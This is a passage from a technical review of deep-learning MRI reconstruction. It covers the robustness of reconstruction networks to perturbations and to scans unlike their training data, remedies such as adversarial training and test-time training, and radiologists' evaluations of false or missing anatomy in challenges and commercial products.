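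That chance can still be negligible. A random error of the same size as a given perturbation must point within about 15 degrees of it to land within a quarter of its length. If the data consist of 10,000 numbers, the probability of this is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because the harmful region may be much larger and there may be a great many such regions. But it means that one successful test with added noise is very weak evidence of how often the artifacts occur. Antun and colleagues call the probability hard to estimate and allow that large statistical tests might show the artifacts to be infrequent.

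Experiments in several kinds of imaging agree with the calculation. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, summarise earlier work as showing that networks are significantly more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than to random ones. In most of those imaging problems, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to the squared size of the perturbation, so the networks did not fail abruptly at some threshold, although the constant of proportionality could be large.

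*Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* brings the search closer to clinical conditions by limiting the added k-space noise to about the level of a scanner's thermal noise and targeting regions where radiologists have diagnosed an abnormality. Noise of this realistic size can degrade the diagnosed detail, but only a search has produced the arrangement that does so. Some of the damage may be unavoidable with any reconstruction method, because noise can cancel a lesion's signal in the measurements if that signal is weak enough.

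Real disturbances are not all random. Antun and colleagues list patient movement, anatomical differences and equipment faults as possible sources of harmful perturbations, and Darestani and colleagues add failed coils and drift in the magnet's field. Both groups give these as reasons to study worst cases, but their perturbation experiments simulate none of them.

If the patient shifts by half a pixel partway through the scan, the k-space lines recorded afterwards keep their strength but change their phase. For a shift across the lines, the phase change grows with distance from the centre of k-space. Halfway to the edge it is 45 degrees, which alters each value by 77% of its own size. Very close to the centre, values change by only a few percent. In the outer lines, this disturbance is much larger than the 8% perturbations in the knee experiment. It also follows a regular pattern, unlike random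 noise or a perturbation found by a search. Finding out how often movement leads a network to produce false anatomy requires testing it on scans with real or simulated movement.

### Training against perturbations

The direct remedy is to include harmful perturbations in training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on clean measurements. Adversarial training instead minimises

E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ]

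where E is the average over the training images. For each image, the computer first searches for the perturbation e, of size at most ε, that does the most damage, and then adjusts the network to reduce that damage. It has to repeat the search as the network changes, which makes training slow. Raj and colleagues replace the search with a second network that learns to produce harmful perturbations while the first learns to withstand them. Their objective also keeps a term for the error on clean data.

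The two-pixel scan shows what this training does and what it costs. The exact inverse multiplies the weak measurement by 10, so a data error of 0.1 changes the image by 1. For a simplified linear version of their method, which uses one perturbation for all images and gives clean and perturbed data equal weight, Raj and colleagues derive a multiplier of

0.1 / (0.1² + ½ · 0.1²) ≈ 6.7

The same data error now changes the image by only 0.67. But on clean data the second pixel comes out at two thirds of its true brightness, whereas the exact inverse recovered it correctly. The first pixel, which the scanner measures well, is unaffected. The added stability reduces accuracy where the measurements are weak, which in a patient may be where a faint lesion is.

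Krainovic and colleagues calculated the cost exactly for a simpler problem, removing noise from a signal that lies in a known subspace. Nothing is missing from the measurements in this problem. Let C be the average energy (squared size) of the signal and Z the average energy of the noise within the subspace. Among the linear methods they consider, the one with the smallest worst-case error has an average squared error on unperturbed data of

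C · Z / (C + Z − ε²)

for ε² below C. With C = 1 and Z = 0.1, the error is 0.091 at ε = 0. Protection against perturbations a tenth the size of the signal raises it by less than 1%, to 0.092. At half the size of the signal, it rises by 29%, to 0.118. The method gains its stability by shrinking its output: it multiplies the signal by 0.91 at ε = 0 and by 0.75 at ε = 0.5. Protection against small perturbations is cheap here, and protection against large ones reduces contrast noticeably.

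Adversarial training does not always make real networks less accurate on clean data. Raj and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, but not on MRI scans, with about one measurement for every eight to twelve image values. With well-conditioned random measurements, adversarial training lowered the error even on clean data. With less well-conditioned ones, the clean error was about the same as under ordinary training, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the size of the perturbation. These results do not contradict the theory, which compares the best possible methods. A network trained on a finite set of images is not the best possible one, and training with perturbations can stop it from relying on accidental features of those images.

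Training with added random noise, known as jittering, takes less computation because it needs no search. For the subspace problem, Krainovic and colleagues proved that jittering with the right amount of noise gives exactly the same method as adversarial training. In their U-Net experiments on ordinary photographs, the two kinds of training were equally effective at making a denoiser robust. For accelerated MRI, jittering significantly improved worst-case robustness but could fall short of adversarial training. The two-pixel scan suggests why. Random noise affects both measurements equally, so jittering also dims the well-measured pixel, which adversarial training leaves alone.

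Evidence from other networks is mixed. Genzel and colleagues suggested that jittering can improve worst-case robustness. Krainovic and colleagues point out that real training data usually contain some noise, which already provides a little of this protection, but they also cite a deblurring network that remained sensitive despite jittering. AUTOMAP's training data also had white noise added, yet Antun and colleagues still made it fail. Too little noise gives no protection, and too much removes detail, such as the text that was washed out in Colbrook and colleagues' test.

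Developers can also build stability into the network. Heckel and colleagues describe designs that constrain the convolutional part to be monotone, which roughly means that moving the input in some direction never moves the output in the opposite direction. Applying this constraint to every possible input improves robustness but can reduce image quality. A more recent design applied it only near realistic images and improved robustness without reducing performance.

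These remedies all protect against errors in the data. Calivá and colleagues used the same idea to protect small anatomical details. They searched for synthetic features that the network failed to reconstruct, then gave those features more weight in training. To test whether the benefit extended to real anatomy, they used a separate classifier to check whether small features in fastMRI knee scans were still present after reconstruction. Protecting small features is closer to the clinical problem than protecting against noise, because a missed tear matters more to a patient than a slightly higher average error.

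## What happens when the scan differs from the training data

Most of the perturbation experiments used scans like those the networks had trained on, with small changes added. In a hospital, the scan itself may differ from the training data. Developers typically train a supervised network for particular body parts, contrasts or sampling patterns, as Çukur and colleagues point out, but scanners run many protocols even for one body part. A new scanner or a revised protocol alone can take a network outside its training data.

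### Which part of the scan has changed

In the measurement model y = Ax + noise, a scan can differ from the training data in the sampling operator A, the noise or the image x, and the errors look different depending on which one changes.

Changes to A tend to cause visible damage, because a network learns to remove the aliasing of the sampling patterns it trained on. Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained a variational network on brain scans with evenly spaced vertical k-space lines. When they switched to horizontal lines, its brain images showed aliasing. Measuring more lines than in training can also make images worse, as in Antun and colleagues' extra-data test. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained a U-Net on knee scans at 8× acceleration, where it reached an SSIM of 0.867.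 On 3× scans, which contain well over twice as much data, its SSIM fell to 0.834, while a U-Net trained at 3× reached 0.921. Lin and Heckel also found that a mismatch in image size between training and use produced artifacts, which largely disappeared when they enlarged the input to fit. Moving from 15 coils to 4 lowered SSIM noticeably, but the images looked almost the same. The change was mainly in overall brightness, which radiologists routinely adjust.

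A change in noise can go unnoticed. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, analyse a simple case in which the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². The best linear denoiser then multiplies the noisy signal by 1/(1 + σ²), so a denoiser trained at σ² = 1 halves its input. On a cleaner scanner with σ² = 0.1, the right factor would be 0.91, so real detail loses almost half its contrast and the image looks pleasantly smooth. If the scanner is instead noisier than the training data, the denoiser leaves too much noise, which a radiologist can see. But real scanners differ in more than noise. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, tested existing methods on unfamiliar scanners at 0.3 and 7 tesla and found severe aliasing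 and distortions.

Changes to x include a different body part, a different contrast (which changes how bright each tissue appears) and a disease missing from the training data. A network trained on knees may leave obvious stripes in a brain image. Other errors can look entirely plausible. The U-Net trained on adults in Bhadra and colleagues' test added false structures to images of children's brains, and a network trained without examples of a lesion might replace it with healthy tissue.

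### Similar losses with different causes

In the Stanford knee test mentioned earlier, Darestani and colleagues compared a U-Net, a variational network, compressed sensing and the untrained ConvDecoder at 4× acceleration. The 18 Stanford scans are three-dimensional, and their slices are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, so they are noisier than the fastMRI scans. All four methods lost similar amounts of SSIM and kept their ranking. The same happened when the researchers trained on knees and tested on brains, or the reverse.

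The images still differed in ways that the scores did not show. Both trained networks left aliasing in some brain images after training on knees, and added vertical artifacts to the lower part of knee images after training on brains. The ConvDecoder was more stable in the knee-to-brain test, while compressed sensing left some aliasing with or without a shift. The researchers concluded that trained networks may not learn a general way of turning k-space data into an image, because their ability to remove aliasing depends on the scans they trained on.

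They also tested the methods on the hardest 10% of fastMRI knee images. To avoid favouring any of the four methods, they reconstructed 995 slices with a fifth network and kept the 100 with the lowest SSIM. All four again did worse by similar amounts. The hard images have more of their energy in the outer part of k-space, which a 4× scan samples sparsely. A few simply had noisy reference images.

A lower score on new data can therefore mean that the network is unsuited to the data or that the images are harder for every method. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel separate the two by training a second network on the new data. The difference between the two networks' scores there is the part of the loss that better training could remove. These are their SSIM results for the U-Net:

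| Shift | Trained on the new data | Trained on the old data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knees to brains | 0.9187 | 0.8521 | 0.0666 |
| fastMRI knees to Stanford knees | 0.7164 | 0.6830 | 0.0334 |
| T2 brains to T1 brains | 0.9026 | 0.8506 | 0.0520 |
| 4× to 2× acceleration | 0.9004 | 0.8385 | 0.0619 |
| fastMRI knees to the hardest ones | 0.6865 | 0.6861 | 0.0004 |

On the hardest images, the gap is almost zero. Training on similar images does not help, because the scan measured too little of their detail. In the other four rows, the network could have done better with the same measurements if it had trained on suitable data.

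This distinction helps explain why untrained methods lose as much as trained ones. Compressed sensing has only the weight λ to tune. Using it with the same λ throughout, Lin and Heckel measured an SSIM of 0.792 on ordinary knee scans at 3 tesla and 0.602 on fat-suppressed ones at 1.5 tesla. Retuning λ for the fat-suppressed scans raised their score to only 0.609. Poor tuning therefore accounted for just 0.007 of the 0.190 loss, and the rest came from the scans being harder. In the 2021 experiments, trained and untrained methods may have lost similar amounts for different reasons, with unsuitable training contributing more to the networks' losses.

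### What an average score reveals about a lesion

A fall in average SSIM means that the images resemble their references less, but the cause could be blur, stripes, a harmless change in brightness or a false structure. Small structures barely affect the average. A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels occupies 100 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320 × 320 image. If SSIM compares windows of 7 × 7 pixels, erasing the lesion affects at most 256 windows. Even if the score in all 256 fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by only 0.0025, far less than any of the first four gaps in the table. A network could therefore improve its average score on unfamiliar scans while erasing lesions.

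Darestani and colleagues also calculated the mean squared error within only the region containing the abnormality in 22 fastMRI knee images with annotated abnormalities. The variational network did best, followed by the U-Net, the ConvDecoder and compressed sensing, the same order as for overall image quality. This helps answer the worry that networks score well overall while reconstructing small features poorly. But the comparison uses averages, so an individual lesion could still be missing from the best method's output. The methods had also been trained or tuned on images from the same collection, so the test does not measure how well they reconstruct small features when the scan differs from the training data.

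A test with artificial features gave a different ranking. The researchers placed bright squares, two to five pixels wide, at random positions in knee images and measured how much of each square survived reconstruction. The ConvDecoder did best, and the variational network did much worse. The researchers suggest that such squares may be a poor substitute for real abnormalities. A network trained on knee images may suppress a bright square because it doesn't look like part of a knee, so the test is more informative about unfamiliar objects than about meniscal tears.

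### Diseases missing from the training data

Lin and Heckel used the fastMRI+ labels to test how well networks reconstruct disease absent from their training data. They trained one set of networks on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities, and another on those images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. They measured SSIM only inside the abnormal regions of test images. The two sets did equally well on both small abnormalities (up to 1% of the image) and large ones. The variational network averaged about 0.948 on small abnormalities with either training set. In the few cases where both versions scored poorly, neither was consistently better.

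Their explanation is that reconstruction networks learn local patterns, such as edges and textures, and that diseased tissue consists of patterns also found in healthy tissue. Other results fit this explanation. Jalal and colleagues' generative model, trained only on brain scans, recovered a meniscal tear in a knee at 4× acceleration. *On the Utility of Foundation Models for Fast MRI* (2025) reports that three methods recovered tumours, swelling and the region around a joint replacement at 4×, although the images used to guide the reconstruction contained nothing similar.

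These results show that a network can reconstruct a disease that does not appear in its training data. The image-translation networks that removed tumours after training on healthy targets used a different loss and learned from unpaired images. The reconstruction tests also used only 4× acceleration, mostly with several coils, so the data contained much of the lesion's signal and the prior had less to fill in.

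### Training on more varied scans

Training on more varied scans is the most direct remedy. Lin and Heckel first found that networks trained on both knees and brains did as well on each as networks trained on one alone, even when one set of scans was ten times smaller than the other. They then trained on 13 datasets with 413,000 slices in total and tested on four others. The table gives the variational network's LPIPS scores, where lower is better. LPIPS works like the perceptual losses described earlier and agrees fairly well with radiologists' ratings.

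| Unseen test data | Better of two fastMRI-only networks | 13 datasets | Trained on the test source | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-view brains, 3 tesla | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Various body parts, 3 tesla | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| Knees, 3 tesla | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| Brains with a new contrast, 0.3 tesla | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

Training on varied data almost closed the gap on two datasets but hardly reduced it on the low-field brains, even though the training data included other contrasts from the same low-field collection. A separate measure of artifacts improved more on those brains, closing about 44% of the gap. The benefit depended on how closely the nearest training images resembled the test images. Variety therefore seems to help mainly by making fewer scans unfamiliar, and a scan unlike anything in the 13 datasets could still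 be reconstructed poorly.

Long training can undo some of this robustness. A U-Net trained on T2 brain images kept improving slightly on similar brains throughout 60 passes through the data, but its knee images got worse after about 15. A developer who monitored only familiar data would miss this and keep training. Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness. When Lin and Heckel fine-tuned networks trained on varied data to one new dataset, the networks improved on that dataset but got worse on all the others.

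### Adapting the network to each scan

Test-time training adapts a network to a new scan without examples from the new hospital. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues first train a network with two loss terms, one for the difference from the reference image and one for disagreement with the measurements. When a new scan arrives, they continue training on that scan alone, using only the measurement term. They hold back some of the measured k-space values and stop when the network's predictions of those values start to get worse.

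For the U-Net, test-time training reduced the first four gaps in the earlier table to between 0.0009 and 0.0042, closing 87–99% of each. The recorded data therefore contained enough information to correct most of the mismatch. Test-time training did not help on the hardest images, where there was almost no mismatch.

The percentages depend on the comparison. The 87% reported for the variational network on Stanford knees is measured against a Stanford-trained network that also used the new method and scored 0.7295. An ordinary Stanford-trained network scored 0.7442. Test-time training raised the fastMRI-trained network from 0.7062 to 0.7247, which closes only about half the gap to 0.7442. The method also fails if the original training did not include the measurement term. In that case, the same network's score fell to 0.6026.

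Adaptation is also slow, taking between 1.2 and 12.9 minutes per slice on a single graphics processor. At ten minutes per slice, a 30-slice scan would take five hours. Like any data-consistency check, adaptation also cannot test a detail that lies wholly in the null space.

### Diffusion priors on unseen anatomy

Jalal and colleagues trained a close relative of today's diffusion models on 14,539 slices of T2 brain scans. Like diffusion models, it works with any sampling mask, and it stayed accurate when the sampling lines changed from vertical to horizontal. It also produced good images of abdomens and knees. On abdomens, compressed sensing and an unrolled network called MoDL also held up, while the variational network and the ConvDecoder got much worse. So methods do not always keep their ranking when the scan differs from the training data, despite the pattern in the 2021 experiments.

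Part of the theory explains how a model trained on brains could reconstruct an abdomen. If the prior gives abdomen-like images a tiny probability p, the scan must supply enough evidence to outweigh it. For random Gaussian measurements, the number of extra measurements needed grows only as log(1/p), which is about 14 when p is one in a million. This result does not hold for k-space measurements in general. If images consist of only a few frequencies and the scan misses them, it records zeros whether the prior is right or wrong, so the data provide no evidence against a wrong prior.

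The evidence from readers is limited. Two radiologists and one neuroimaging researcher ranked the method best on knees and about equal to the others on abdomens and brains, but they judged overall quality and did not look for missing lesions. The method took 16 minutes to reconstruct each high-resolution brain image, while a trained network takes seconds.

A later diffusion method learns from small patches instead of whole images. *Patch-Based Diffusion for Data-Efficient, Radiologist-Preferred MRI Reconstruction* (2025) trained the method only on T2 images and tested it on two other contrasts at 7× acceleration. The patch-based method was more accurate than a whole-image diffusion model and a classical method. This suggests that local patterns carry over between contrasts better than the layout of a whole image does.

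### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models cover a much wider range of scans. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SDUM*, trained one unrolled network on many types of heart scan and entered it in a competition with test data from unseen hospitals, other diseases, a 5-tesla scanner and children. It had the highest PSNR in all four categories. PSNR expresses average pixel error in decibels (dB), and a 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error. The network led the next method by 1.04 dB for children but only 0.12 dB for the disease category. These scores rank the competitors, but without a network trained on each test group for comparison, they do not show how much accuracy is still lost on scans unlike the training data.

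*ReCoFlow-MRI* (2026) applied a generative model trained on fastMRI brain scans, unchanged, to an MRI-Linac, a scanner combined with a radiotherapy machine. The model produced better images of a volunteer's brain than the comparison methods. For a test object containing a regular grid, the developers first fine-tuned the model on 282 images of the grid.

Shang and colleagues trained mostly on images with no anatomy in them. They turned ordinary photographs into 1.1 million simulated scans, each with its own random coil arrangement, varied the noise level widely, and added the fastMRI brain data. They tested the resulting model, SIM, on 13 unseen datasets acquired at 0.3 to 7 tesla, without adapting it to any of them. On every dataset they used for comparison, it beat the next-best method by 1.06 to 3.95 dB, so its mean squared error was 22% to 60% lower. A version trained only on simulated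 scans was almost as good. When they trained larger and larger networks on fastMRI brains alone, the results on unseen data eventually got worse.

SIM was still less accurate on unfamiliar scans. Its PSNR was up to 5.64 dB lower on unseen data than on fastMRI brains, compared with 10.01 dB for a variational network trained on fastMRI. Some of that loss must come from harder or noisier scans. SIM preserved the shapes of a brain tumour, a liver lesion and blood clots, and radiologists in a blinded study of 150 scans rated its images highly for diagnostic use.

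Training on photographs may reduce one source of plausible false anatomy, because the model has not learned to fill in a typical brain where the data are ambiguous. But the main comparison used an effective acceleration of only 3.2×, and the simulated scans used the same sampling masks as the tests. With several coils and that much data, most of the task is removing aliasing, which follows the same physics in every body part. At higher acceleration, more of the image has to come from the prior, and photographs contain no information about what is likely in a brain.

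### Public data that make results look better

Some shifts go unnoticed because researchers train and test on synthetic k-space data instead of raw scanner data. Raw data are scarce, but finished MR images are plentiful, so they often download images and apply a Fourier transform to create k-space data. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* that this can make a method look much better than it is.

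One cause is zero padding. Many scanners surround the measured k-space grid with zeros before computing the image, which enlarges the image without adding information. They then combine the coil images by a nonlinear formula. When a researcher transforms such an image back to k-space, the padded area contains artificial nonzero values, so the grid looks like a complete scan even though all the real measurements lie in its central part. The usual random masks sample the centre most densely, so they keep more of the real data than the stated acceleration implies. In one example with twofold padding, a mask that kept 17% of the whole grid kept 38% of the real measurements, so the nominal 6× acceleration was effectively 2.6×.

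Shimron and colleagues measured the effect by processing raw fastMRI knee data in this way. Twofold padding, a common default in commercial scanners, lowered the reported error by 26–42% for compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which learns small image patterns from the scan itself) and a neural network. JPEG compression also lowered the reported error, because it discards detail that is hard to reconstruct. The reference image has lost the same detail, so leaving it out does not raise the error. At the standard compression setting, one network's error was 30% lower although its images looked no different.

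When researchers apply a network trained on processed data to raw data, they create a distribution shift. In the knee tests, performance fell by up to 47%. The images became blurrier, and some fine details in and around the meniscus were barely visible. Shimron and colleagues advise researchers who have to use processed images to look for padding at the edges of k-space, crop it, and report every processing step. Otherwise, they warn, a paper could claim good images at 10× acceleration when the effective acceleration was only 2×.

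## How often false or missing anatomy is found in clinical evaluations

Tests with pasted cysts and deliberately harmful noise show that learned reconstruction can produce false anatomy, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary patients' scans. Better evidence comes from radiologists who compared learned reconstructions with standard scans. In two public competitions, they saw both lost and invented details at 4× and 8× acceleration. Studies of commercial products, which usually accelerate scans less, have mostly found the images good enough for diagnosis. However, only a minority of those studies clearly looked for small lesions, and most were too small to measure how often a rare error occurs.

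### Lesions lost in the 2019 fastMRI challenge

In the 2019 fastMRI challenge, research teams reconstructed undersampled knee scans without access to the full data. The organisers' paper, *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020), reports 33 entries in three tracks: 4× and 8× acceleration with 15 coils, and 4× with a single simulated coil. The organisers sent seven radiologists a sample of images from the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track, along with the full-scan references.

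At 4× acceleration with 15 coils, all four finalists' reconstructions lost a subtle subchondral osteophyte, a small bony outgrowth under the joint cartilage. At 8×, none of the four clearly showed a tear in the meniscus.

Unfamiliar data cannot explain these losses, because the organisers divided the patients at random between the training and test sets, and all the scans came from one manufacturer's scanners. The organisers point out that any reconstruction method might have lost the osteophyte at this acceleration. Every entry was a trained network, so the results cannot show whether a conventional method would have preserved it.

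The lost tear was less surprising, because the organisers had chosen 8× to push the methods beyond reasonable limits and see how they failed. The radiologists also rated their diagnostic confidence from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the finalists' averages were between 1.9 and 2.0 at 4× and between 2.3 and 3.1 at 8×. One 8× scan contained moderate distortion from a metal implant, but despite fears that it would, this did not degrade any of the finalists' reconstructions.

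The radiologists ranked overall image quality and did not make diagnoses, so the challenge produced no count of missed lesions. Knoll and colleagues call this a substantial limitation.

### False vessels and grooves in the 2020 challenge

The second challenge used brain scans and a more clinical test. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 entries from eight groups, again in three tracks. Two tracks used Siemens scans, one at 4× and the other at 8×. In the third, the transfer track, networks trained on Siemens scans had to reconstruct 4× scans from GE and Philips machines. A neuroradiologist chose six cases per track, ranging from tumours and strokes to normal ageing. Six other radiologists then ranked the three finalists in each track by how well their images showed the abnormality, using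 the full scan as a reference.

The organisers published a hallucination from each track, all in images with high SSIM scores. At 4×, one finalist's image contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field nearby. At 8×, another finalist's image had blurred tumour edges and a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. In the transfer track, an image contained a false sulcus or a prominent false vessel.

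Some networks turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a sulcus or a vessel, so a reader would miss the lesion and see false healthy anatomy in its place. In at least one case, the organisers concluded that an intermediate layer of the network had created an artifact and later layers had reshaped it into something that looked normal.

The 4× and 8× scans came from the same hospital and make of scanner as the training data, so a network can produce false anatomy without a change of scanner. Changing the scanner still made the results worse. GE scanners discard some extra frequency samples that Siemens and Philips scanners save, and this difference alone made many networks useless on GE data until their developers adapted them.

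To measure how far the radiologists agreed, Muckley and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of readers and n is the number of entries they rank. Each entry's ranks are added to give a total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With six readers and three entries, the formula reduces to S/72. If all six readers give the same order, the totals are 6, 12 and 18, so S is 72 and W is 1. If all six rank the same entry first but split evenly over second and third place, the totals are 6, 15 and 15, so S is 54 and W is 0.75.

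Averaged over the cases, W was 0.457 at 4×, 0.386 at 8× and 0.781 in the transfer track. The organisers attribute the two low values mainly to two teams with almost identical SSIM scores. This cannot fully explain them, because W would still be 0.75 if the readers had split evenly on how to rank those two teams and agreed on the rest. Ties aside, the readers must also have disagreed about first place in some cases.

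W measures how much radiologists agree about which reconstruction is better, so a high W is little evidence that any of them is safe. Several radiologists saw no major differences in how the 4× images showed the disease, so some of the disagreement at 4× probably arose because the images were about equally good. Agreement was highest in the transfer track, but several radiologists said that none of the images in that track or at 8× would be acceptable.

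The challenge does not provide a hallucination rate either. The organisers published examples but did not count how many images contained false anatomy, and they knew of no automatic method for finding it. They also chose the cases for their abnormalities, with subtler ones at 4× and more obvious ones at 8×, so even a complete count would not give the rate in ordinary patients.

### New artifacts in a commercial product

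*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Siemens' Deep Resolve Boost, a product already used in hospitals. The accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, and matched or exceeded the quality of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. But new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

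Iagaru and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but an artifact is not necessarily a hallucination. Haller defines an artifact as any feature of an image that does not correspond to actual anatomy, which includes streaks, bands and ghost copies of moving tissue that no radiologist would mistake for a lesion. An image can contain a faint new band and still deserve a good rating, so the high quality scores are compatible with the 84.8%. The 84.8% is also not an upper limit on hallucinations, because a lesion that disappears leaves no artifact to count.

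In two patients, the accelerated FLAIR images contained new artifacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for abnormal tissue, even though these images had less noise than the standard ones and looked slightly better overall. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

This kind of cross-check is a safeguard in practice because a brain examination usually contains several sequences, each with its own measurements. A false lesion in one will often be absent from the others, but an erased lesion is harder to catch this way because nothing in the image prompts the radiologist to look again.

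Haller gives two examples of lesions that became harder to see. In the first, a commercial tool shortened a FLAIR scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, but several small white-matter lesions became fainter, and a radiologist could have missed them. In the second, a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, readers missed five metastases on the accelerated images. Tumours under 4 mm that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed. However, that study's scan protocol was unusual and needlessly lowered the resolution by also reducing the measurements along each k-space line. Finding a tiny metastasis may change little for a patient with many known tumours, but it could change the diagnosis of a patient with none.

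### Studies that found accelerated scans as good

An interchangeability study tests whether switching to the new scan changes the diagnosis more often than switching radiologists does. Suppose two radiologists agree about a meniscal tear in 90% of patients when both read the standard scan, and in 88% when one of them reads the accelerated scan instead. The switch then adds two disagreements per hundred patients. If the researchers had decided beforehand that this was acceptable, they would call the scans interchangeable.

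Recht and colleagues found learned and standard knee scans interchangeable in *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3T* (2020). Muckley and colleagues treat that result as clinical validation at 4×. Based on it and the losses at 8× in 2019, they place the limit for two-dimensional scans somewhere between 4× and 8×. Johnson and colleagues also found the scans interchangeable in *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023). Their study is closer to hospital practice than the challenges were, because their scanners collected less data from the start, while the challenges deleted lines from complete scans.

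These studies are good evidence against a common loss of accuracy but much weaker evidence against a rare one. An error that hid a tear in one patient in 500 would lower agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to detect in a study of a few hundred people.

More recent studies are also mostly favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) tested Deep Resolve on 26 patients, with 113 pairs of accelerated and standard sequences of the brain, spine and nearby regions. Four neuroradiologists rated image quality without knowing which images were accelerated. The accelerated scans took half the time and preserved image quality, but the ratings did not cover how well particular lesions could be found.

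There is evidence that learned reconstruction can help detect stroke. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* reports that Sebastian Altmann's team in Mainz found acute ischemic lesions, areas of recent damage from blocked blood flow, easier to detect on accelerated scans than on conventional ones. *Deep Learning Enhances Fast Brain MRI* (2026), a larger study, tested a network that enhances images from NeuroMix, a rapid brain MRI protocol, using paired fast and conventional scans from 350 patients. The network improved the images' clinical quality scores and lowered their measured error, but some artifacts remained.

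### Better-looking prostate scans and cancer detection

Studying rare errors requires more scans than a panel of radiologists can reasonably read, so Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) used a network to read them in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*. They converted finished T2 images of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals to simulated k-space data, removed lines from the data, and reconstructed the images with a U-Net. A second network, trained only on full scans, then searched 306 test scans for likely cancers that expert radiologists had outlined.

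The detection score is the area under a curve that plots the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient, from 0.1 to 2.5. Dividing the score by 2.4, the width of that range, gives the average share of lesions found.

| Images | SSIM | Detection area | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | reference | 1.58 | 66% |
| 4×, zero-filled | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
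| 4×, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| 8×, zero-filled | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 8×, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

The rise in SSIM in this study is relative to the zero-filled images, while the drop in detection is relative to the full scan. The U-Net's improvements in cancer detection over the zero-filled images were slight, and neither was statistically significant. At 4×, it made the images look much better but recovered almost none of the lost detection.

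Measured per patient instead of per lesion, the detector's sensitivity was 84% on both the full scans and the 4× reconstructions, but its specificity fell from 75% on the full scans to 54% on the reconstructions. Among 100 men without a likely cancer, false alarms would rise from 25 to 46. In one example, the U-Net's image had a slight break in brightness in the outer part of the prostate, and the detector marked a lesion it had not found in the full scan. In another, the detector missed a lesion it had found in the full scan.

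Radiologists might not be affected in the same way. Van Lohuizen and colleagues did not train the detector on reconstructed images, because hospitals do not retrain radiologists for each new technique either. But networks can be more sensitive than people to small changes in texture, so some of the loss may come from testing the detector on images unlike those it was trained on. One experienced radiologist compared full and reconstructed images in 30 cases. The radiologist's agreement with the detector about which cases had changed was low at 4× (a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderate at 8× (0.4). At 4×, the uncertainty range included zero.

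The simulation was also harder than a real 4× scan because it had no separate coil data. In the 2019 challenge, single-coil entries averaged an SSIM of 0.707 at 4×, while 15-coil entries reached 0.895 even at 8×, which uses half as many lines.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found a similar difference between networks and people. Detection networks trained on conventional scans did worse on learned T2 reconstructions, while radiologists generally did about as well as on standard images. In one study of 77 men, an examination of 3 minutes 28 seconds performed comparably to one of 25 minutes 45 seconds, though part of the time saved came from leaving out some sequences.

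However, the evidence about radiologists is limited. Only six of the studies of T2 imaging tested its effect on a clinical task, and the median test group had 46 people. Results were mixed for detecting cancer that had spread beyond the prostate. Ursprung and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the image-quality results, so less favourable studies may be missing from the literature.

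### Acceleration in products and in experiments

Many of the worst examples come from higher accelerations than hospitals normally use. The gap is widest in heart imaging. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* (Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues, 2023) reports accelerations of about 2× to 4× for conventional methods and describes a learned method that works at 50×.

| Setting | Acceleration |
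|---|---|
| Commercial tools in Haller's review | typically 2–4× |
| Commercial FLAIR example with fainter lesions | about 5× |
| fastMRI challenges | 4× and 8× |
| T2 prostate studies reviewed by Ursprung and colleagues | 1.6–7.7× |
| Heart scans, conventional methods | 2–4× |
| Heart scans, one learned experiment | 50× |

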